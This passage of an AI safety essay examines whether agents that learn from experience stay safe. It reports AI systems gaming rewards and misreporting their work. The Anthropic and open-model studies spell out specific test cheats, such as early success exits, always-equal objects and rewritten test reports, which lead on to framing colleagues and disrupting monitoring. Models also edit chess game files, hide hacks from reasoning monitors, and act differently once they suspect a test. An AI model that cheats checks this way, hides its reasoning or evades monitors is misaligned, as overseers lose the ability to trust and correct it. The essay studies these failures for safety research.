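user's values move by α × (assistant's picture − user's values) + w × (values suited to current conditions − user's values)

Here λ is how fast the assistant updates, α is how strongly it influences the user, and w is how fast the user learns from the world. If conditions change at a steady speed v, the user's values eventually trail behind them by a constant distance:

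lag = (v/w) × (1 + α/λ)

Suppose v is 0.01 and w is 0.1. Without an assistant, the lag is 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05 triples it to 0.3, while one that updates ten times faster raises it only to 0.12. Users may not notice the lag, because in the model they trust an assistant that agrees with them, even when both are out of date.

The model assumes that some set of values suits current conditions best and that moving towards it benefits the user. Real norms sometimes change for the worse, and an assistant might then benefit a user by helping them resist the change. The result is better evidence against freezing an assistant's picture of its user than against fixed rules on matters such as deception.

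A network can also lose its plasticity, or ability to learn. Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024) that standard networks trained on a long series of tasks gradually get worse at learning new ones, until they do no better than a shallow network. This is the opposite of catastrophic forgetting. A health agent that had lost its plasticity would be less likely to drift, but user feedback could no longer correct it.

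The proposed remedy repeatedly resets a small fraction of the network's least-used units to random values, which gives the network fresh units to learn with. This could damage the agent's values, because a refusal that the agent needs once a year may depend on units that seem unused the rest of the time.

### What a one-time safety test is worth

A safety test before release describes the agent at release, so how long the result stays useful depends on how much the agent's behaviour changes afterwards. Cho and colleagues prove that, for any given request, the chance of a safe answer can change by at most √χ², where χ² is the measure of behavioural change that Laidlaw and colleagues use in their penalty. If an update has a χ² of 0.0001, the chance of a safe answer changes by at most one percentage point. At a χ² of 1, the limit is 100 points, so the earlier test no longer guarantees anything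 about the agent's safety.

A developer would have to measure χ² on the dangerous requests themselves, which the agent may rarely receive in its daily work. Small changes can also add up. If each of a hundred updates lowered the rate of safe answers by half a percentage point, the rate would fall from 100% to 50%, yet each version would look almost the same as the one before. So a developer who tests every update, as Cursor does several times a day, should compare it with the original release as well as the previous version.

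Frequent testing works better against gradual drift than against sudden drift. It would have shown Absolute-Zero's decline as a trend. The drift was sudden in a customer-service agent that Shao and colleagues simulated for 100 rounds and tested every ten. The agent looked stable until round 50 but had collapsed by round 60, because in between it had granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating and learned that refunds please people.

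Developers can't use published rates of drift to decide how often to test. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that task success fell from 87.3 to 50.6 percent in drifting systems. These figures come from simulated workflows, so they illustrate what drift might look like but don't measure how fast any real agent changes.

Developers also have to test safety separately from ability. An agent that has just learned something useful will do better on tests of ability, but those tests don't measure whether it still refuses harmful requests. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents*, a 2026 survey, warns against treating gains in ability as evidence of safety. Shao and colleagues recommend running a set of safety tests on every change an agent makes to itself before the change takes effect, and keeping earlier versions known to be safe. The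 tests should run on a copy of the agent, because the original may remember them and learn how to pass.

Testing is feasible for a company with one model. But if a million users each have a health agent with its own memories, the company has a million different agents to test, and the result for one may not hold for another.

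## What is lost when people no longer supply the training signal

A chat model learns its scruples, which later training can erode, from human text and human ratings. An agent that learns mainly from measured results would get far less of either. Human data also teaches a model manners, makes its reasoning readable and lets a person reject a bad idea before anyone acts on it, though Silver and Sutton treat such data chiefly as a limit on ability. Developers who stop using human data will need other ways to get these benefits.

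### What an experience-driven agent would have instead

A pretrained model learns habits of conduct as well as facts. Most doctors and coaches in its training text don't threaten their clients, so a chat model giving health advice rarely does either, and nobody has to write a rule against it. An experience-driven agent would learn only from its reward, so if it were rewarded for improving users' sleep and threats got them to bed earlier, it would learn to threaten them.

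Today's models also get their readable reasoning from people. Silver and Sutton point out that developers designed current reasoning methods to imitate human thought, for example by training models on written examples of people thinking or by rewarding steps that match a person's. Their agent would instead plan with its world model. Engineers could inspect that model's predictions if they were about things people can observe. Even then, they might see that the agent expects the user to stop complaining, but not whether it expects the user to be content or to have given up.

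Human prejudgement works as a veto. When a rater marks down the advice "stop taking your heart tablets", no patient has to stop taking them. An agent that learns only from results finds out from the patient. Suppose the health agent thinks of 100 unusual plans, of which 90 would help the user and 10 would cause an injury. A doctor who reads them first rejects 8 of the harmful plans and 30 of the helpful ones:

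| | Helpful plans tried | Injuries |
|---|---|---|
| No doctor | 90 | 10 |
| Doctor reads plans first | 60 | 2 |

The 30 lost plans are the ceiling that Silver and Sutton complain about, but that ceiling also prevents 8 injuries. Preventing them is well worth losing a third of the good plans if the injuries are heart attacks, but not if they are sore calves.

A company could keep the doctor as a gatekeeper and still train the agent only on results. However, a blocked plan never earns a reward, so the agent would gradually learn to write plans that doctors approve. The doctor's job would also get harder over time. *Foom & Doom 2* describes an AI that has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company, while a weaker AI checks one in a thousand of its decisions. Each decision depends on everything the first AI has learned, so Byrnes argues that checking even this sample is hardly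 easier than redoing the whole project. A doctor who saw one recommendation from an agent that had studied a patient for a year would face much the same difficulty.

### Whether copied decency survives heavy RL

Byrnes thinks that reward makes agents ruthless by default, and that RL is already eroding the decency language models copied from people. He divides a pretrained model's behaviour into nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and everything else, such as incoherence and bad temper. Suppose these make up 60, 3 and 37 percent. Training on human ratings removes most of the incoherence and bad temper. But the raters can't tell the two kinds of nice behaviour apart, so the ratio stays at 20 to 1, and they now make up about 95 and 5 percent of the total.

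Byrnes expects the next stage, RL on checkable tasks, to favour treacherous behaviour. He describes a trade-off in which models become more competent but less trustworthy. Developers can reduce the loss of trustworthiness by fixing bugs in training environments, some of which let early models succeed by lying and cheating. He doesn't know whether they can eliminate it. He also rejects the idea that language models are the safer route to very powerful AI. He thinks they could become that powerful only if RL determined far more of their behaviour, which would remove the main reason today's models are mostly harmless.

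The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Byrnes, replying that if agents like MuZero return, developers will probably build language models into them. Pure RL agents lost out last time because they weren't much use for the tasks people cared about. Greenblatt expects weaker versions of any new kind of agent to come before the powerful ones, and thinks that training on human feedback, interpretability and methods for controlling untrusted models would all carry over. Silver and Sutton's essay also allows an agent to use a language model to choose actions or simulate their consequences.

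A language model can be part of an agent without supplying the agent's values. A health agent might use one to predict how a lonely user would respond to pressure, then pressure the user because the predicted response would increase its reward. The agent would be using knowledge of people learned from human text to pursue a goal that came from its reward.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), at Anthropic, give a reason to expect more than knowledge to carry over. In their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If that's right, RL starts from a character that already has scruples and mostly adjusts it. They leave open how completely this describes current models, whether some of a model's agency could come from outside the Assistant, and what happens as the amount of RL grows.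 A commenter on *The persona selection model* considered the last question especially important and pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which RL starts to significantly affect a model's character as it comes to use more computing power than pretraining.

Some evidence suggests that the human character a model gets from pretraining would persist through RL. Byrnes himself notes that the RL stage has changed a model's weights much less than pretraining did, and Shenfeld and colleagues found that RL erases relatively little of what a model could do before. Neither observation is conclusive, because a small change to the weights might still alter a model's character. An agent without pretraining would also have no human character to preserve.

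### The model that learned to cheat

An Anthropic study from November 2025 comes closest to measuring Byrnes's exchange rate. MacDiarmid and colleagues used RL to train language models on coding tasks from the company's production environments, which the models could pass by cheating. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes how those models came to cheat. Some had a description of the cheats in their prompt. Others had learned about them earlier, from synthetic documents that MacDiarmid's team added to the training text.

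The models could cheat in three ways. A program could exit with the code that signals success before the tests ran, return an object that evaluated as equal to anything the tests compared it with, or rewrite the test report so that every result read "passed". Once a model had tried one of these cheats, RL reinforced it because it earned the same reward as a correct solution.

The models that learned to cheat then misbehaved in evaluations unrelated to the coding tasks. They pretended to share their developers' aims, cooperated with malicious people and sabotaged work. The RL stage had not directly rewarded any of this.

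When the training prompt presented cheating as acceptable, the models could learn to cheat without the wider misconduct. Models told not to cheat took longer to start and ended up more misaligned. Preventing the cheating also reduced the wider misconduct, as did safety training on a varied set of situations.

Giving a model permission to cheat can make it better behaved, even though the cheating earns the same reward either way. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* explains this by comparing a child who learns to bully with one who learns to play a bully in a school play. A model that cheats against instructions is acting like an untrustworthy character, and training makes it more like that character in general, whereas a model that cheats with permission is only following instructions.

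Researchers call the technique inoculation prompting, and its effect can be very clear in small experiments. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters solved arithmetic puzzles in an environment where they could tamper with the test. During training, their prompt said that the test would "pass perfectly", and they learned to cheat nearly every time. When the researchers removed that sentence, the models almost stopped cheating.

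Developers can't rely on such a clean result. In a separate study of the technique, Anthropic researchers found it hard to predict which prompts would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect.

Both problems would be worse for an agent that learns throughout its life. Inoculation depends on the developer withdrawing the permission to cheat when training ends. A continual learner that keeps the permission goes on cheating. If the developer withdraws it while the agent is still learning, any cheat the agent discovers afterwards is unauthorized, which is the condition that made Anthropic's models worse. The developer would also have to write the permission before knowing which cheats the agent would find.

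### What happened with open models

Outsiders can't inspect Claude's weights or Anthropic's training process, so Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 percent of them, which made cheating by far the easiest way to earn reward.

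When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most of the training settings. When the models knew about the cheats only from some 70,000 synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and both GPT-OSS models didn't. The table shows how often the Olmo models then misbehaved in three of the tests:

| Model and training run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Misaligned answers to questions about alignment |
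|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% |

Wider misconduct followed, but most of the increase came from a single test, and two runs of the same model could differ a good deal. Golechha and colleagues also trained comparison models in the same environments with the cheats disabled. The 7-billion-parameter model drifted slightly towards misalignment even then, so cheating can't explain all of the change in the version that could cheat.

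In runs that combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS-120B learned to cheat and became significantly less misaligned overall, the opposite of what the theory predicts. For two of the four models, the documents alone raised misalignment before any RL, which Anthropic had not found. Some of the harm may therefore come from exposure to text about cheating.

The remedy's effect on wider misconduct was also less clear than in Anthropic's study. Golechha and colleagues trained the smaller Olmo model with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a request to cheat to an instruction not to. The model learned to cheat under every version, soonest when asked to and latest when told not to.

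They suggest that the misconduct spreads when a model goes from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". This step may require a firmer sense of self than many open models have. Some of these models struggle to give their own name. Other possible reasons are that their models were too small, or that the three cheats were so easy to memorise that the models learned nothing more general.

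If this explanation is right, cheating leads to other misconduct because the model learned from people that those who cheat tend to be untrustworthy in other ways. An agent trained without human text would lack that association, so learning to cheat on a test wouldn't by itself lead to other misconduct, and telling it that cheating was allowed wouldn't help prevent any. It would learn only that cheating is rewarded, and whether it went on to frame a colleague would depend on whether that was rewarded too.

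### When reward reaches the written reasoning

Overseers can catch a good deal of cheating by reading what a model writes before it acts. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had a language model read o3-mini's reasoning on coding tasks. This could catch far more reward hacking than watching only the actions and outputs. The monitor could even be a weaker model, GPT-4o, which matters if agents become more capable than the people and programs overseeing them.

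An obvious next step is to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a cheat. The OpenAI researchers found that this could produce more capable and better-aligned agents if the optimisation was light. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) has since described a case in which it went wrong, when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning of a model.

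Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run that didn't feed into any released model. During training, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest hacking became 26 percent more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

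It helps to turn these percentages into counts. Suppose the model made 100 hacks at the start and, in line with the 26 percent rise, 126 over the same number of tasks at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Silent hacks | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On these figures, the number of hacks mentioned in the model's reasoning fell by only a tenth, while the number of unmentioned hacks quadrupled. A developer who judged progress by the wording alone would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, hacking-related wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in such wording.

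The run doesn't show that the model was trying to hide anything. A penalty on certain words makes them rarer whether or not the model understands why, and the hacks continued because they still earned reward. But the hacks become harder for an overseer to spot, just as they would if the model were hiding them on purpose.

Reward can also affect a model's reasoning when nobody penalises its content. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo models with the standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Models trained with a higher penalty cheated about as often, but more of them wrote as though they were solving the problem honestly and then submitted the cheat. This may be because the penalty discourages words that the original model wouldn't have written, and the original model didn't write about cheating. Golechha and colleagues ran too few comparisons to be sure the effect is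 real. If it is, it's a problem for anyone who hopes to preserve human values by keeping a model close to human text, because the models' reasoning stayed closer to the original than their conduct did.

Monitoring also depends on a model being unable to easily control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at such control than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the benchmark for measuring it didn't exist yet.

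None of this was measured on an agent that never reasoned in language. Google could count silent hacks because most hacks weren't silent to begin with. If an agent planned in numbers learned from scratch, every hack would be silent from the start, and engineers would have to rely on its actions or on tools that interpret the network's internal state. The OpenAI comparison gives some idea of what would be lost, since monitoring actions and outputs alone was much less effective. But such an agent couldn't mislead anyone with honest-sounding reasoning, and its overseers would know they had no reasoning to read.

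This loss matters less if people can check the agent's work another way. Silver and Sutton point out that AlphaProof learned to prove theorems quite differently from human mathematicians. Nobody needs to follow its search, because a proof checker can verify the finished proof, but no program can similarly verify that a year of health advice was honest.

### The errors in human data

Silver and Sutton answer that human data passes on human mistakes. An agent trained to imitate human reasoning, or even to match experts' answers, may inherit flawed assumptions and biases found throughout the data. They say that without contact with reality, it will become "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge".

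Human data can also teach an agent bad conduct. Anthropic's researchers note that the cultural image of AI includes the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A model that learns what an AI is like from human text will learn from these stories too. The open models that got worse just from training on text about cheating suggest that this concern is more than theoretical. An agent that had never seen human data would not have these characters to copy. Human raters also have faults, including a weakness for flattery.

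Experience corrects false beliefs much better than it corrects bad values, because false beliefs lead to failed predictions. A bias against some group of patients might never show up if the reward didn't measure how those patients fared, and the agent could discard honesty along with its errors if lying earned a higher reward. Anthropic suggests improving the human data by adding better AI role models to it.

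Silver and Sutton also say in a footnote that experience and human data aren't exact opposites, since a dog learns entirely from experience but people are part of that experience. An agent that lives among people could learn a great deal about them without reading anything they wrote. But a dog is born ready to care about human approval, because people have spent thousands of years breeding dogs that get on with them. In an experience-driven agent, that concern for approval would have to come from the reward function.

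## Whether the safety record of game-playing systems carries over to the open world

Some agents have already learned almost everything from experience, and they have harmed nobody. DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess, shogi and Go and, by playing against itself, became better than any person at all three. Its predecessor AlphaGo Zero did the same for Go alone. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, Silver recalls that during 40 days of training AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years. It then dropped some of them for openings of its own, which professionals now study.

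Game-playing systems had no human text to learn good behavior from and no human raters to satisfy, yet they were not dangerous. Learning from reward is therefore not dangerous in itself, and anyone who fears agents that learn from experience has to explain what else would make them harmful.

The training method is self-play, in which a system improves by competing with copies of itself. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes how it works in KataGo, an open-source Go program modelled on AlphaZero. A neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses both outputs to search through possible continuations. Training then adjusts the network's suggestions towards the moves found by the search, and its estimates towards the results of the games.

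AlphaZero's training teaches it only to win. It will give up any piece to do so and will defeat even the weakest opponent, which is harmless because nothing on a chessboard matters outside the game. Its good safety record may therefore be due more to the game than to the agent.

### What the game provided

Five features of board games kept these systems safe. The table shows what happens to each feature with the kinds of agent Silver and Sutton propose.

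| Board game | Health agent | Business agent | Science agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator is exact | No program can predict exactly how one person will respond | Customers and rivals change their behaviour | Simulators are accurate for some materials and poor for others |
| The rules fix the reward | Sleep and ratings stand in for health | Profit leaves out harm to others | A strong material may also be toxic |
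| No move can alter the score | The agent can influence the watch, the sleep log and the user | The agent can influence accounts and reviews | The agent may control the instruments that measure its results |
| Starting again is free | An injury remains | A bankrupt firm stays bankrupt | A laboratory can replace a sample but can't undo a leak |
| Nobody lives on the board | The user is part of the environment | So are customers, staff and rivals | So is anyone near the laboratory |

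The precedent is stronger for some agents than for others. An agent that looks for new alloys in a good simulator, and leaves people to decide which ones to make, has most of these protections, while the health agent has none.

### Exploits inside closed worlds

A new simulator is more likely than chess to have undiscovered gaps in its rules, because people have played chess for centuries. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite reward.

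After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build forts out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area and locking them in place. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but at around 380 million games the seekers began to "surf". They climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the fort. They could do this because the simulator let agents move themselves even when they were off the ground, so an agent could stand on a box, grip it and carry it along.

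An early version of the play area had no edges, and Dharna and colleagues report that the hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers enclosed the space and added a 10-point penalty for leaving it. The hiders also found an angle at which they could push a ramp through a wall, so the seekers could never use it.

In most of these cases the reward measured hiding correctly, and the fault was in the simulated physics. The faults did no damage because the researchers could fix them and start again. But the surfing appeared more than 200 million games after the stage they had expected to be the last, so a long period without new exploits was poor evidence that the agents would find no more.

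An agent that plans with a learned world model, as Silver and Sutton recommend, uses a simulator that no person wrote. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Ha and Schmidhuber trained an agent entirely inside a neural network's imitation of the video game *Doom*. The agent scored well by moving in ways that stopped the imitation monsters from firing or made their fireballs fade away. These moves don't work in the real game, so a policy that relies on them fails there. A health agent with a faulty world model would likewise favor treatments whose benefits the model overestimates. It could correct the model from real measurements, but only after someone had taken the treatment.

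Physical environments offer more to exploit than their designers notice. In another case from the collection, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best designs so far, to develop a circuit that would produce a steady signal at 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit scored almost perfectly, but its signal turned out to be unsteady. The circuit was working as a radio receiver, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, which were stable enough over the two milliseconds that the test measured. The researchers hadn't thought of those computers as part of the experiment. The algorithm found this design by keeping whatever scored well, without any knowledge of radios or intention to cheat.

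### Superhuman and still unreliable

One might expect a superhuman Go program, at least, to be reliable. Go has an exact simulator and a correct reward, and in theory, idealised versions of self-play converge on a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could query KataGo's network without limit, but it could not see the weights, and in a game it could only place stones or pass. It learned to get KataGo to form a large ring of stones, all of which it then captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Training the adversary took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo, and the adversary otherwise played so badly that amateurs could beat it.

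KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions that contained the trap. This worked against the original adversary. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, retrained that adversary against a repaired version, and its win rate went from zero back up to 92 percent. They also put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for new attacks and KataGo learned to defend against them. The table gives results for several versions, each against an adversary trained to beat it or a close relative:

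| KataGo version | Search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before the repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, before the repair | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, after training on the trap | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, after more of the same | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, with newer attacks added | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

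About 64 search steps are enough to make KataGo superhuman. The adversaries differ from row to row, so the figures don't show a steady trend, but the repairs did help: attacks took more computation to find and succeeded less often when KataGo searched more. None of the repairs removed the weakness, and most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring. Tseng and colleagues also replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, which had the same weakness. They suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may never reach the positions it misjudges.

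This is a failure of reliability, not intent. KataGo's reward was exactly what its designers wanted, and the program never tampered with it or pursued another goal, yet it made a blunder that a novice could learn to avoid. A health agent with a perfect reward function could likewise give excellent advice to nearly everyone but confidently give dangerous advice to a patient with an unusual combination of illnesses. Solving the alignment problem that Byrnes describes would not prevent this.

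Wang and colleagues attacked a frozen program, whereas an agent that keeps learning could adapt after its first few losses. KataGo's retraining is a rough test of this, and it mostly taught the program to recognise the particular attacks it had seen. An attacker also doesn't need special access. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The expert could also give the bot a nine-stone head start and win.

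### Chess with the files in reach

AlphaZero could only move pieces, but a language model that plays chess through a computer can also run commands, which may give it access to the program that keeps score. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had several models play from losing positions against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person. According to the summary in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 altered the game's files in a substantial fraction of games instead of accepting defeat. Older models without reasoning training, including GPT-4o, tried this only after a hint that ordinary play would fail.

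The board and the rules were the same as AlphaZero's. But in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) criticize the result as evidence about AI in general because it comes from a single toy setting.

The models may also have misunderstood what they were allowed to do. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined this in a later chess test by Dean Valentine, in which models could secretly consult a chess engine. Valentine told the models that the aim was to measure whether they could beat the best chess algorithms. No language model can do that without help, so a model might reasonably conclude that help was allowed. When Phan and colleagues changed only the sentence about the aim, to mention chess ability "with other players", GPT-6 Astra's cheating fell from 90 to 15 percent of games and Claude Fable 5.1's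 from 30 percent to none. Each figure comes from only twenty games, and nobody has made the same change to Palisade's test, but part of Palisade's result could have a similar explanation.

Wording doesn't account for all such cheating. In CheatBench's own board games, models play chess or Go against another model from a favourable starting position, so they have a fair chance of winning honestly. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to use the engine. GPT-6 Astra tried in 25 percent of games, GPT-6 Sol in 82 percent and Grok 4.7 in all of them.

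For two models, good conduct in these games did not carry over to other tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 2 percent of its board games but looked at a competitor's work in every task that involved preparing documents for a client. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at chess or Go but cheated every time in five of the benchmark's other nine categories. These results are the most direct evidence available on whether safety in a game carries over.

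All these systems are language models, so they might have learned to cheat from human text rather than from reward. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open models, each with one model from before RL on reasoning tasks and one from after, in eight settings where the models could game the instructions. Specification gaming was between 32 and 170 percent more frequent after RL. Much of that training had used mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, but gaming also rose by an average of 43 percent in settings unrelated to code. Some of the increase reflects greater ability, since the earlier models often couldn't get far enough in a complicated task to cheat.

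### When only the scorekeeper is fixed

In some domains between board games and the open world, the agent faces an endless variety of problems, but a fixed program still checks its answers. Formal mathematics is the clearest example, since AlphaProof's checker rejects every wrong proof. People still have to make sure the formal statement means what they intended, because the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

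This is safe because of the checker, not the subject. CheatBench also asks agents to prove open conjectures on their own, while leaving within their reach an archive that supposedly contains someone else's proof. No program checks whether the proofs are correct. The nine agents went into the archive in 52 to 98 percent of attempts.

Absolute Zero, whose models write their own coding puzzles, goes a step further than AlphaProof. In the original version, which Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) present in *Absolute Zero*, a puzzle might ask for a program's output, for an input that would produce a given output, or for the program itself. Besides its reward for correct answers, the model receives one for setting a puzzle, which depends on s, the share of its own attempts that succeed:

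reward for the puzzle = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The model earns a reward of 0.75 for setting a puzzle that it then solves in two out of eight attempts. It earns nothing for puzzles that it always or never solves, which pushes it towards puzzles it can solve only some of the time. This training raised the average mathematics scores of two pretrained models with 7 billion parameters by 10.9 and 15.2 percentage points, even though all the puzzles were about code.

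Zhao and colleagues also describe an "uh-oh moment". While working on a puzzle, a version of their system built on the open model Llama-3.1-8B wrote that its aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They present this as an example of occasional worrying reasoning and ask for further research.

One strange passage is weak evidence of a hidden goal, because Llama had learned from human text, which includes many descriptions of scheming machines. The reward depended only on the answer, so it neither encouraged nor discouraged what the passage said. A fixed scorekeeper protects the score, but the rest of the model can still change, as suggested by later tests in which Absolute Zero models had become less safe.

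### What a simulated world can reveal

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, intends to keep some of the protections of a game by training its agents in simulations. In an April 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he said this would help with safety because researchers could watch how an agent treats others, including less intelligent ones.

In one variant of the hide-and-seek project, Baker and colleagues rewarded the hiders for keeping food away from the seekers and hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders went looking for the seekers, pushed them into a corner and trapped them there behind long boxes. A designer would want to know that an agent might do this before putting it among people.

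Imprisoning the seekers was the best move in a game where the seekers' interests didn't count. If the designer added a penalty for trapping others and retrained the agents, the trapping would probably stop. But the agents might have learned to leave others alone, or only to avoid one way of confining them in this simulator. The designer couldn't tell which until an agent found a way of confining someone that the penalty didn't cover.

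Observation also works less well if an agent can tell that its surroundings are artificial. Federico Cassano, who led research on Cursor's coding model Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes works out whether its environment is fake, and behaves differently in training than in production. He says that in a fake environment it tries tricks that might bring more reward. Cohen fears the reverse, that an agent will behave well in a test and badly after release. Cassano gives no figures, but if he is right, a simulation can make an agent look either worse or better than it is.

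In CheatBench, agents that said they suspected a test of their honesty cheated in 74.6 percent of cases, compared with 62.3 percent of cases for the others. So suspicion didn't make these agents behave better on the whole. The comparison can't show that suspicion made them worse, because finding the planted bait gives an agent both a reason to be suspicious and an opportunity to cheat.

An agent like the one Silver plans might be less able than a language model to recognise a simulation, because it would have read nothing about AI tests and never seen a real environment to compare with the artificial one. This advantage for testing would last only until release, when the agent would meet real people for the first time. If it kept learning, it would discover which of the simulator's rules no longer applied. For example, if simulated victims always complained and real ones often kept quiet,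 the agent would learn the difference.

If an agent gets through n independent simulated trials without causing harm, one can be 95 percent confident that its rate of harm in simulation is below about 3/n, or three in a million after a million trials. This bound carries over to the open world only if situations arise as often there as in the simulator and the agent behaves the same way in both. KataGo had played a vast number of games against itself, and people had used it for years without exploiting its weakness. An adversary found the weakness by steering games towards positions that KataGo would hardly ever have reached by playing itself. Researchers are therefore likely to learn more about an agent by using simulations to search for its worst behaviour than by waiting to see what emerges.

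## What recommender systems show about learning from engagement

Silver and Sutton list likes among the events that could serve as rewards, and software has been learning from likes for well over a decade. Recommender systems choose what each person sees next on Facebook, YouTube, TikTok or X, based on earlier responses. Unlike board games, feeds involve real people, and companies have run them for years on measured events such as clicks and viewing time, making them the largest trial of grounded rewards so far.

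### How a feed puts posts in order

When a user opens an app, the recommender narrows the available posts to a shortlist. Trained models then predict how likely this user is to like each post, comment on it, share it or keep watching. The recommender multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results and puts the highest scores at the top:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(share) + …

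Developers keep retraining the models on what users did with the posts they saw. The models learn the probabilities from this data, but people choose the weights. Real formulas are longer than this one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten predictions, including whether the user would reply or stay on a tweet for at least two minutes. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which draws on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, reports that a full formula often has hundreds of extra terms.

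A small example shows how much one weight can matter. Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 15, and the models make these predictions for one user:

| Post | Like | Angry reaction | Comment | Score if anger is worth 5 | Score if anger is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's wedding photo | 20% | 0% | 1% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Attack on a politician | 5% | 6% | 1% | 0.50 | 0.20 |

With the same posts, user and predictions, the attack ranks first when an angry reaction is worth 5 points, and the wedding photo ranks first when it is worth less than 2.5.

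Most ranking models of this kind predict how the user will respond to a post now, and the formula doesn't account for how the post will change what the user likes next month. YouTube is the best-documented exception. In *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (2019), Google researchers described an RL system that proposed YouTube videos for other models to rank. It gave each recommendation credit for what the user watched over the next four to ten hours. That period extends beyond the immediate click but is far shorter than the months or years over which Silver and Sutton want agents to plan. Platforms publish little about their current systems, so they may use RL more today.

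For now, people do most of the judging of long-term effects. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically test a change on some users for one or two weeks before launching it. They may also compare users who received a team's changes with a group who never did, over six to twelve months.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In late 2017, Facebook's users were liking, commenting and resharing less than before. Metz, reporting on internal documents for CNN, says the company drew up a plan that December to rank its News Feed by a new measure called "meaningful social interactions", and launched the new ranking in early 2018. Gizmodo recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a way to prioritise personal connections.

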